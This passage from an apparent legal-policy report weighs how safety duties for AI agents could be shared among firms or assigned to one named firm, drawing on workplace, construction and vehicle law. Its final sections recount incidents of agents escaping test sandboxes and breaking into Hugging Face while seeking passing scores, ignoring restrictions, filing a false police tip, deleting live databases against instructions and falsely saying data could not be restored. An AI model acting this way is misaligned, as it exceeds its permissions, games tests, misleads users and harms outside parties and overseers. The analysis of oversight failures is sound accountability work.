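WorkSafe said after the ruling that it was considering an appeal, but none seems to have followed. *Health and Safety*, an article by the law firm Edmonds Judd about a 2026 reform bill, ends its account of the case with the High Court's decision. WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe's Statement on High Court decision* notes that the convictions of six other organisations remain, so the ruling removed only one firm from the group of duty holders.

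Like the island's owner, an AI laboratory licenses access to something it does not use itself, sets conditions and collects a fee. On the High Court's reasoning, selling access would not by itself make the laboratory responsible for the warehouse, and neither would a usage policy that forbids dangerous applications. The point about usage policies is sensible, because a laboratory should not face a lower risk of liability for having no policy.

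But a laboratory that hosts its model has control that Whakaari Management lacked. It can count requests as they arrive, refuse one, or suspend a customer the same day. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is much more like the island's owner. Unlike the owner, though, the developer designed the source of the risk, so an upstream duty might apply to it however little control it kept.

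The result might also have been more open to argument in Australia. New Zealand firms must act to the extent that they have, or "would reasonably be expected to have", the ability to influence and control a matter. Australia's section 16 also disregards agreements that remove that ability. An Australian prosecutor could have argued that the owner was free to close the island until it signed the licences. But section 16 determines how far an existing duty extends, and the High Court found that the company had no duty.

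Later in 2025 the same court took a broader view of the primary duty. Scoop's *High Court Decision* describes the case of Safe Business Solutions, a consultancy that had agreed to write a traffic plan for a site that two haulage companies were moving into. Before any plan was in place, someone drove a telescopic handler, a kind of forklift, into a worker. The consultancy pleaded guilty after failing to get the charge dismissed, then appealed on the ground that it had no duty. Justice Grau accepted that it had no power to stop the traffic, but ruled that it did have a duty because it could have produced the plan.

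The software house looks a lot like that consultancy, because it plans part of its client's work and the plan affects people on the site. The laboratory is less like it. Justice Grau distinguished the consultancy from upstream suppliers because the consultancy had a direct connection with its client's work, and a laboratory that doesn't know the warehouse exists would say it has no such connection.

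New Zealand has since changed its law so that, from 1 April 2027, landowners will generally have no safety duties towards people using their land for recreation. Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law* explains that this protection does not apply if the recreation is part of the landowner's own business, but that charging a nominal access fee does not by itself make it part of the business. Whakaari Management's business was licensing the tours, so the new rule might not have protected it, and a court would still have had to decide whether it was in control.

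### Knowledge in one firm, control in another

Regulators outside workplace safety have met the same difficulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act and the rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services. The research, which received funding from Microsoft, a seller of AI services, found that knowledge of the risks is divided among the firms. It also found that some risks appear only when the parts of a system interact, so perhaps nobody knew of them beforehand.

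Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argued in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. No firm in the conveyor case fully meets that condition. A duty to consult can help a firm meet it by giving knowledge to one that already has control. For example, the software house could remove the lock permission in an afternoon if somebody told it that people work inside the machines.

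Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the user firm and hold the other firms responsible according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They discuss three ways to extend responsibility to suppliers.

Regulators can impose duties through contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that their suppliers disclose developments that could affect the service, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering financial customers special contract terms. AI suppliers may be less willing to do so because they would be making promises about behaviour they cannot predict.

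A legislature can also regulate suppliers directly, as the EU's AI Act does, but general rules may fit a particular industry poorly. For example, a developer may have to document the known biases in its training data, but it can't say how they will affect one bank in Frankfurt and another in London.

The third route is Britain's critical third parties regime, which began in 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. Regulators also review it annually. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026.

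A workplace version of that regime could let an inspector examine a laboratory before an accident, which none of its customers can do. It would need a different trigger, because no single conveyor threatens an economy. A reasonable one would be the risk that an update makes agents in 1,000 warehouses misread completion notes. Foreign governments might object to British inspectors supervising their companies, and if every country set up its own inspections, the laboratory would face overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules.

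Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance instead. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and to allocate responsibility clearly among their own staff and with outside suppliers. An inspector could not enforce it, but guidance of this kind can help a court decide what a careful firm ought to have known.

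Firms that share a duty also need to know how well the agent must perform. Where the law requires something like reasonable care, Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. People who do the job could then give evidence about how a human would perform. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly compares self-driving vehicles with "careful and competent human drivers".

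That standard would be too low for the conveyor. If a human planner wrongly marked one repair in 500 as finished, twice the agent's rate of one in 1,000, the agent would pass easily. But having technicians release the locks in person would remove the remaining risk at little cost, so safety law would require it no matter how well the agent compared with the planner.

Comparing one agent with one person also misses that agents can fail together. Reed and colleagues warn that financial firms using similar models may all make the same move at once. One bad update could give a thousand agents the same fault overnight, whereas human planners would make their mistakes at different times.

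### Whether anyone performs a duty that everyone holds

Critics of shared duties reply that when everyone is responsible for a job, it often doesn't get done. The contractor assumes the operator has checked the agent, the operator assumes the software house has, and the software house trusts the model.

Suppose three firms each run an independent check that catches 90% of dangerous lock releases. Only one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each firm relaxes because it expects the others to be careful, and its check now catches only 50%, one in eight gets through. A single firm that knew no one else was checking, and caught 90%, would let through one in ten. Three firms are therefore safer than that single firm as long as each catches at least 54%, which is well below the 90% they started with.

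The calculation holds only if the checks are independent. If all three firms rely on the agent's own report that the repair is finished, one mistake in that report gets past all three checks.

Handovers are another weak point. In *Applying WHS principles to the regulation of AI in the workplace*, Betzien, Rountree and colleagues describe a failure that occurred when the Melbourne Cricket Ground introduced AI security screening. The system flagged two men, but the manual check was inadequate, and the men allegedly entered with firearms. They attribute the failure partly to poor allocation of roles. They recommend defining who is responsible for AI safety and, in some cases, moving that responsibility from the shop floor to the managers of the software.

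Under Section 16, each firm remains answerable for its own failure and gains nothing from blaming the others, which answers part of the objection. The firms can still divide the work. They could agree that the technician will release every lock, write that down and check occasionally that it happens. They could also name one firm to coordinate the others, as British construction law requires on sites with several contractors. Each firm would still have to act if it learned that the arrangement had failed.

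Sharing a duty does not necessarily make all three firms pay for the same precaution, either. Once technicians release the locks in person and the agent's account can no longer release them, a £30,000 approval step would remove no further risk, so requiring one would not be reasonably practicable.

Small firms may find all this consultation a burden, and New Zealand's 2026 reform eases it for them. From April 2027, a business with fewer than 20 workers that shares a duty with a larger one must cooperate on critical risks but need not cooperate on lesser ones. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law* explains that a risk can be critical because an accident would be severe, even if it is unlikely. A conveyor that could crush someone would qualify, so a software firm with ten workers would still have to cooperate. Simpson Grierson notes that the Labour Party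 promised to repeal the reform if it won the November 2026 election.

A harder problem is that firms can consult only those they know about. The laboratory has never heard of the contractor, and the contractor may not know that an agent is using its system. A warning about the model would have to pass from the laboratory through the software house and the operator to the contractor, and any of them could fail to pass it on. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality will often limit what suppliers share. They add that a firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to know. The "ought reasonably to know" test in Australian and New Zealand law reduces the benefit of ignorance, but a regulator then has to prove what a firm should have found out.

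Inspectors also have limited time, so if there are four duty holders, they may well go after the nearest one with a building to visit, which would usually be the warehouse operator.

### Shared duties in the conveyor case

Under the Australian model Act, at least three firms would probably be in breach in the first version of the case. The contractor let an outside account clear its safety lock, the operator used that account without limiting it, and the software house built an agent that could use it. All three could be guilty over the same conveyor, and none could reduce its own fault by proving that another was also at fault, though a court might give them very different penalties.

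The contractor could have prevented the accident on its own by removing the permission from the account, and the software house could have done so by blocking the command in its program. The operator could have insisted on either change or stopped using the agent. A practical advantage of a shared duty is that the technician is safe if just one of the firms does its job.

The laboratory's duty is less certain. If it has one, it would probably be limited to measuring and reporting its model's errors, unless the laboratory learned of the lock from a tool description or a customer's report.

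In the second version, the agent deletes the contractor's records. The duty to consult covers health and safety, so the firms would not have to discuss a purely financial risk. They might well have found it anyway, because anyone who listed what the agent's account could do, to check whether it could clear a lock, would also have seen that it could delete files.

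## The case for naming one responsible firm in advance

After the accident, the technician's lawyer would have to trace the command to the warehouse operator's account, then to the software house that ran the program behind the account, and then to the laboratory that supplied the model. Each firm would have a reason to answer slowly. If the law had required one firm to declare itself responsible for the agent before the agent acted, the lawyer would know where to start, and so would an inspector who visited a month before the accident.

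Finding out who is responsible after an incident could be very hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' agents and routes the home's traffic through nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route.

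Naming a firm also deals with the main weakness of shared duties, which is that each firm may leave the job to the others. In the earlier example, three firms relaxed and each caught only half of the dangerous lock releases, so one in eight got through. If one of them knew the job was its own and kept catching 90%, only one in 40 would get through, even if the other two stayed relaxed, provided the checks were independent.

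Other firms could keep their duties if one firm were named as responsible. In British construction law, the named firms coordinate everyone else, and the rest stay answerable for their own work.

### The principal designer and principal contractor

Under the UK Government's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, a client must appoint one firm as principal designer for the planning stage and another as principal contractor for the building work if more than one contractor is likely to work on a project. The client must make both appointments in writing before construction starts. If it fails to make either one, it must carry out the missing firm's duties itself, so a site always has someone in charge of coordination.

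The principal designer must identify foreseeable risks in the design, eliminate or control them so far as is reasonably practicable, and pass on safety information to the other designers and contractors. The principal contractor draws up a safety plan, organises cooperation on site and keeps unauthorised people out. Either of them can give directions that other contractors must follow, which is probably the most important power in the scheme.

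The regulations also make it hard to appoint a firm in name only. A firm must not accept the role unless it has the necessary skills and experience. The client must take reasonable steps to check that it does, and then to ensure that the firm does the job. On larger projects, the client notifies the regulator and displays the notice in the site office, where any worker can read it.

A similar rule for agents would treat the user firm, here the warehouse operator, as the client. Before the agent received its first login to another firm's system, the operator would have to appoint a firm in writing to coordinate safety, or coordinate it itself.

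Construction law also has a rule that would address the problem of the foreign laboratory. If a design is prepared abroad, whoever commissioned it must ensure that it meets the designer's duties, provided they are established in Britain. Otherwise the client must. For an agent, this responsibility would probably fall to the software house, or failing that, the warehouse operator. Neither can inspect the model's training, but they could refuse to buy a model that came without test results.

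The 2015 regulations themselves probably do not help the technician. Their definition of a structure includes fixed plant, so rebuilding the whole conveyor system might count as construction work. But a repair by a single contractor would not require either appointment.

### Tall buildings and self-driving cars

The Building Safety Act 2022 determines who is responsible for a building without requiring anyone to appoint them. Parliament passed it after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. In England, it applies to occupied residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Anyone who owns the common parts of such a building, or is legally obliged to repair them, is an "accountable person". If there are several, the one that owns or must repair the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person.

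That firm must register the building before residents move in, and prepare a report on the risks of fire and structural failure and how it is managing them. The other accountable persons must still manage the risks in their own parts of the building. If the firms disagree about which of them is the principal, a tribunal can decide.

This works because a building's exterior has an owner. An agent has no obvious single owner, since different firms own the model, the program around it and the accounts the agent uses. But the conveyor has an owner, and a law could name the owner of any machine an agent can start.

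Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a car can legally count as self-driving on British roads, the government must authorise it and designate an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. That firm must be of good repute and good financial standing. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally, and regulators can fine it, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorisation.

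The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, that person does not commit an offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and for taking over when the car gives a proper warning. This protection keeps them from becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

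A 2018 Act covers compensation separately. The insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed.

The driver's protection should not extend to the warehouse operator, because the operator decides what work to give the agent and which accounts to let it use, while a person in a car cannot redesign it. The operator's maintenance supervisor is more like the driver, since the supervisor may have only a few seconds to notice a bad command.

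### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a register of firms that provide agents to consumers. He introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July 2026. The bill lists no other sponsor and is now before the Commerce Committee.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would give people the right to have an agent use online platforms with more than 50 million American customers for them. Any firm that "operates or offers" such an agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could let firms register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration.

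The draft also gives the agent duties like those of a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first. The agent would have to:

- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, or causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm
- keep real-time records of what it does for the user
- get the user's express, specific and revocable permission before passing its authority to another firm's agent.

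No contract or consent form could waive these duties. The draft imposes them on software, which is odd because software cannot pay a fine. It therefore also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and it treats a "pattern or practice" of violations as the provider's own. A single violation might therefore not lead to a fine, although another clause lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent has broken the duties and does not mention a pattern.

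The larger limitation is that the duties protect the agent's user. The technician is not the user, and the contractor's job system is not a platform with 50 million customers. The draft leaves a working group of government agencies to develop proposals on harm to businesses from an agent's "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that reviewed the bill as introduced, found that it does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without its user's authorisation. A victim could look up the provider but would still have to establish who owed the money.

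The register might not identify just one firm, because one firm can operate an agent that another offers. People who run an agent for themselves would also count as providers. If that rule covered businesses, a warehouse that built its own agent would register itself.

### Identifiers and algorithmic corporations

A register is useful only if people can link an act to an entry in it. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, partly so that investigators would know whom to investigate and others would know whom to contact to shut the instance down. Warner's draft would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for withdrawing its authority in real time.

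Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for tying every act of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. They compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. They think it is not enough, because an owner may instruct an agent carefully and still be unable to watch every decision it makes. They also want "thick" identity, which would divide AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty could fall on the unit that misbehaved.

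Arbel and colleagues propose to achieve both with a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would own it and would have to disclose their ownership. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and the law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried the certificate. The company would need money for computing power, so they expect the AI systems managing it to avoid wrongs for which it would have to pay damages.

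This incentive is better at deterring deliberate misconduct than at preventing mistakes like the one in the conveyor case. The agent cleared the lock because it wrongly treated the repair as finished, and the threat of a penalty does not stop an agent from misreading a note. The threat might still lead a well-run A-corp to add a check with the technician, as it might any other company.

The certificate alone would not protect the technician either. A court can refuse to recognise a contract that lacks the certificate, but this would not stop a conveyor that an uncertified agent had restarted. To prevent the restart, the contractor's job system would have to reject commands without a valid certificate. Even then, the agent in the conveyor case would probably have had one.

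An A-corp could also run out of money. Arbel and colleagues see the A-corp as a way to separate the assets an agent can use from the rest of its owner's property. If an A-corp with £50,000 deleted the contractor's records, the contractor would be £350,000 short unless it could recover that amount from the owner. Arbel and colleagues would let owners be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but the contractor would have to prove that the owner could have done so.

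In Britain, moving the agent into a separate company would not remove the warehouse operator's safety duty, because under *Octel*, having its conveyors repaired would still be part of the operator's own undertaking.

### Naming a person inside the firm

Naming a firm does not settle who inside it has to act. British financial regulators deal with this through the Senior Managers regime. The government introduced it in 2016, when confidence in oversight of the industry was low after the financial crisis, according to the UK Government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

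The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take those steps, whereas under the 1974 Act a firm has to prove that it did enough. The Act also allows prosecutors to charge a director whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the firm's offence, but they have to identify that director after the offence.

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *The Mills Review*, by executive director Sheldon Mills, on how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that none of the review's respondents wanted to change the existing model of accountability. The review does not recommend any new senior manager roles.

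The Mills Review describes five levels of AI autonomy and predicts difficulties as people hand over more of the work. At the first three levels, AI helps on request, works alongside people or leads with their guidance, and the regulatory regime works well. The difficulties begin at the "Approver" level, where AI prepares the work and a person signs off the key steps, and continue at the "Observer" level, where AI carries out approved actions and a person monitors it. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a risk that the regulator will be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" for the outcomes of AI-mediated decisions.

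The agent in the conveyor case was at the Observer level at best. The £30,000 approval step would move it to the Approver level, where the review still identifies a problem. To address it, the review suggests clearer FCA guidance on what counts as reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI before and during use.

Kirk and colleagues doubt that a firm could satisfy the regime just by saying that a person remains in the loop. They advise firms to document what that person should do, when they can intervene and how they should escalate a problem. Octel's permit system failed because it lacked this kind of detail.

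The review is about harm to consumers, but a warehouse operator could take the same approach to injuries at work by naming its head of maintenance as the person responsible for what the agent is allowed to do to machines. That would help only if the head of maintenance could overrule the department that bought the agent. Naming a manager also wouldn't settle which firm was responsible, since the software house and the contractor could each name one of their own.

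### Many clients and agents that call other agents

A building project has a plan, an end date and usually one client. An agent might book repairs on Monday and negotiate with suppliers on Friday, and the software house that runs it might run the same product for 50 businesses, so it is not clear what a single named firm would be responsible for.

Construction law already lets several clients on the same project agree in writing that one of them will count as the client. The others keep a few duties, such as cooperating and sharing information. But the 50 businesses do not share a project, so they would have little reason to agree on one firm.

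A better solution would be to name a responsible firm for each connection to another firm's systems. The software house's 50 customers would have 50 written appointments, each listing the systems the agent could reach and the commands it could send. Any new command would need a new entry. That would be too much paperwork for every office tool, so the rule should apply only where a command could put someone in danger.

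Agents that call other agents are harder to keep track of. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that writes a financial report by having one agent search for news, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. They warn that accountability is difficult to track in large systems of this kind, and that central oversight may not be possible.

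Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the record of which firm sent the first agent. The record then has a 77% chance of surviving five handovers and a 36% chance of surviving 20.

The record would be more reliable if every agent in the chain had to present the first firm's identifier and outside systems rejected any agent without it. The first firm would then be answerable for agents it had never heard of, which is harsh but would give it a good reason to limit what its agent could delegate. Warner's draft is milder, requiring the user's permission and placing the same duties on the next agent. Users who receive dozens of these requests may well approve them all without reading them.

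Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the technology for governing agents in this way does not exist yet, and in particular that there is no reliable way to record why an agent did something. This is a serious problem for a duty of loyalty, because an honest mistake about what a user wants can look just like an agent favouring its provider. It matters less for the conveyor, because an inspector mainly needs to know which account cleared the lock, when, and which firm was responsible for that account. An ordinary log can show all three.

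### A named firm without control

A firm that agrees to be named may not be able to prevent harm. Construction regulators have some experience of this problem. Until 2015, a "CDM co-ordinator" coordinated safety during the design stage. The 2015 regulations replaced the co-ordinator with a principal designer, whose role an explanatory note describes as more central because it must be held by a designer with control over that stage. Lewis Silkin's *CDM 2015* (2017) reported that there still seemed to be confusion about who should be the principal designer.

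Naming one firm could also create a market in scapegoats, in which a small company with no engineers and no money to pay a fine might agree to put its name to thousands of agents for a fee. Rules on competence and financial standing, like those for principal designers and self-driving car companies, would make this harder. A rule that the other firms keep their own duties would make it less attractive, because those firms could still be prosecuted.

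Control can also change after a firm is named if the laboratory updates the model, so the firm would need either advance notice or the option to keep using the old version for a while.

### The named firm in the conveyor case

Applied to the conveyor, the four laws and proposals would name different firms:

| Approach | Firm named | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Construction regulations | The software house if the operator appoints it, otherwise the operator | They keep their own duties and must follow the named firm's directions |
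| Building Safety Act | The operator, if it owns the conveyor | They manage the risks in their own parts |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Probably the software house, as the firm seeking authorisation | The operator's supervisor gets some protection from prosecution |
| AI AGENT Act | The software house, as the registered provider | The technician gains nothing, because the duties protect the user |

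The construction approach fits best. The operator can stop the agent and does business with both the software house and the contractor, so it should be the named firm unless it appoints another. The operator might want to appoint the software house, which knows more about the agent, but a software house that knows nothing about isolating machinery should refuse the appointment.

Whichever firm took the role would need the power to:

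- see every command that the agent's accounts can send, including in the contractor's job system
- suspend the agent at once, at any hour
- direct the contractor to remove a dangerous permission
- obtain the model's error rates and advance notice of updates.

The operator could probably get the first three through its contracts. The software house could not direct the contractor unless the operator or the law gave it that authority. Either firm would find the fourth hard to get, since neither has much leverage over a large laboratory.

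The named firm could have prevented the accident with the first and third powers alone. It would have found on its list the command that clears the lock, and had the contractor remove that command. The firm could also put a notice beside the conveyor, as builders do in a site office, warning that an agent may be able to restart the machine and giving a number to call. A technician who read it would have good reason to isolate the power by hand.

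In the second version, the contractor would know which firm to contact about its deleted records. But being named safety coordinator would not make that firm liable for the £400,000. Parliament could copy the insurance rule for self-driving cars, so that the named firm's insurer paid the contractor first and then sought to reclaim the money from whichever firm was at fault.

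## Who could have prevented the harm in recorded incidents

Naming a responsible firm does little good if it cannot notice a problem and stop the agent in time. The same is true of the other answers, so the disagreement between them is partly about facts. For each recorded incident, it helps to know who created the risk, who set the agent's permissions, who could have stopped the agent, and who noticed the problem and how soon. None of the incidents below is known to have injured anyone, but in several an agent had more access than its task needed, as in the conveyor case.

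### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect their full abilities. Some agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

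OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the tests, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers.

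OpenAI published its own technical report in August. Its timeline includes at least three points at which staff could have intervened:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop.
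- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared software store, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added protections. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about attacks on its own systems, which led staff to start shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. They connected the agents to the break-in the next day, a week after it had ended.

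Keeping the tests shut down after 5 July, until someone understood what the agents had been doing, would very probably have prevented the break-in. Stopping the June run might not have, because the July agents got out through a different flaw. A longer shutdown would have delayed some research, but that delay is minor compared with the risk of an attack on another company.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about the message board in early July or did not see why it mattered, though other staff had already seen it. Within one firm, as between firms, the people who know about a problem may not be the ones who can stop it. OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell and who could stop a test, and it now plans to write one. A legal duty to consult other firms would not have fixed this internal problem.

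OpenAI could also have used the monitoring it runs on its commercial products, which it concluded would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Blocking every dangerous action would have defeated the purpose of the tests, but a monitor that only alerted a person would have interfered with them much less.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI, within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that the company still did not know which model the attacker had used, so it could not know whom to ask to stop the agents. An identifier linking each agent to OpenAI would have helped, if the agents had carried one and left it intact. Commercial AI models also hampered the investigation by refusing to analyse the attack data, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

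Other firms and people contributed to the harm. Hugging Face had two flaws in how it processed datasets, which it later fixed. The software store, made by JFrog, had flaws that nobody had known about. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. Under a shared duty, each might have been partly accountable, but OpenAI was the only firm that knew the agents existed and could switch them off.

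The break-in also bears on when a developer's duty should start. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A duty that began when a developer put a model on the market would not have covered the unreleased model, which was the main cause. The duty in Section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act does not depend on a product being put on the market.

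The outside investigation explains what the agents did much better than why nobody stopped them. OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt notes that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The evidence about missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. It is probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but OpenAI may have left out others.

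### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The case depends heavily on foreseeability. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources, broke its internal policies, and misled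 the public about its safeguards.

This theory describes the risk broadly, as the possibility that an agent trained to be persistent, tested on hacking and stripped of some safeguards would escape and attack somebody. The argument is much stronger for July than for May, because by July OpenAI had watched agents take over one of its own systems. OpenAI could reply that the agents used flaws nobody had known about, but it is foreseeable that some unknown flaw exists, which is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier.

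OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards. His first point may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is a weak defence on foreseeability, because OpenAI will find it harder to show that the attack was a surprise if every major laboratory had identified the problem.

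Bonta also objects to making outside firms pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. That objection supports putting the main duty on the firm that creates the risk, even if the outside firm could have closed a gap in its own defences. A British safety prosecutor would have an easier task than Bonta on foreseeability, because *EGS* removed the need to prove it, but a break-in at a company that stores datasets may not endanger anyone's health or safety.

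The remedy Bonta wants resembles a safety inspector's improvement notice because it would change how OpenAI tests its next model. But it would come after the attack, and the court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations. An inspector with the same power and access to OpenAI's alerts could have used that power on 5 July.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's disclosures involve less damage and a longer delay. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

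In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. *Fortune* reported the episode in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police's spam filter worked, but they did not know that an AI model had sent the tip and could not have stopped it from sending more. Anthropic could have let the model read websites but not submit forms on them. That would have taken some realism out of the tests, though probably much less than the complete suspension that followed. A false tip can do its harm within days, so if detectives had taken this one seriously, a warning two months later would have been of little use to them.

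In the Philadelphia case and the Hugging Face break-in, the developer was also the configurer and the user firm. OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models, decided what the agents could access and ran them for their own research. In each incident, the first three positions would all hold the same company responsible, so these incidents cannot settle how three separate firms should divide a duty.

Anthropic also reported incidents in which a second firm had a role. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, they all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

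The partner had built the tests, so its role was closest to that of the configurer in the conveyor case. Anthropic was still the user firm, and it had removed the safeguards that come with its released products. Either company could have checked from inside the test environment whether an outside website responded. This check takes minutes and requires no knowledge of how the model works. The model had much less chance of preventing the harm. Even a model trained to be careful with real systems needs someone to tell it which systems are real, and this one was acting on false information about where it was.

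### Agents that deleted databases

Coding agents offer better examples of incidents involving separate firms, because one company often supplies the model, another the tool and a third the computers that hold the customer's data. An early case came in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent several times not to change anything, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

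The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried, and it worked.

Replit built the agent on other companies' language models and ran the environment that held the database. Lemkin could only instruct the agent not to make changes, because Replit offered no setting to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones and developing a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

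The Replit case is good evidence for placing a duty on the configurer. Better training might have made the model more likely to obey Lemkin, but separating the databases protected every customer's live data even if the model disobeyed. Replit could also make that fix once for everyone. The case is less useful for questions about outside firms, because the business that used the agent lost its own data.

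A deletion in April 2026 involved four firms. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its recent backups.

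Some of PocketOS's customers, which were car rental firms, could no longer see their bookings as people arrived to collect cars. These firms were in the same position as the contractor in the conveyor case, and may not have known that there was an agent.

Each of the four firms could have prevented the loss:

- PocketOS could have kept the credential out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup elsewhere.
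- Cursor could have held every destructive command until a person approved it.
- Railway could have offered credentials with narrower powers, or delayed the deletion so that the customer could cancel it.
- Anthropic could have trained the model to ask before doing something it could not undo.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Some software engineers who read his account blamed him for leaving a powerful credential where an agent could find it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an old command that lacked the delay Railway applied to other deletions. Railway recovered the data and added the delay to that command.

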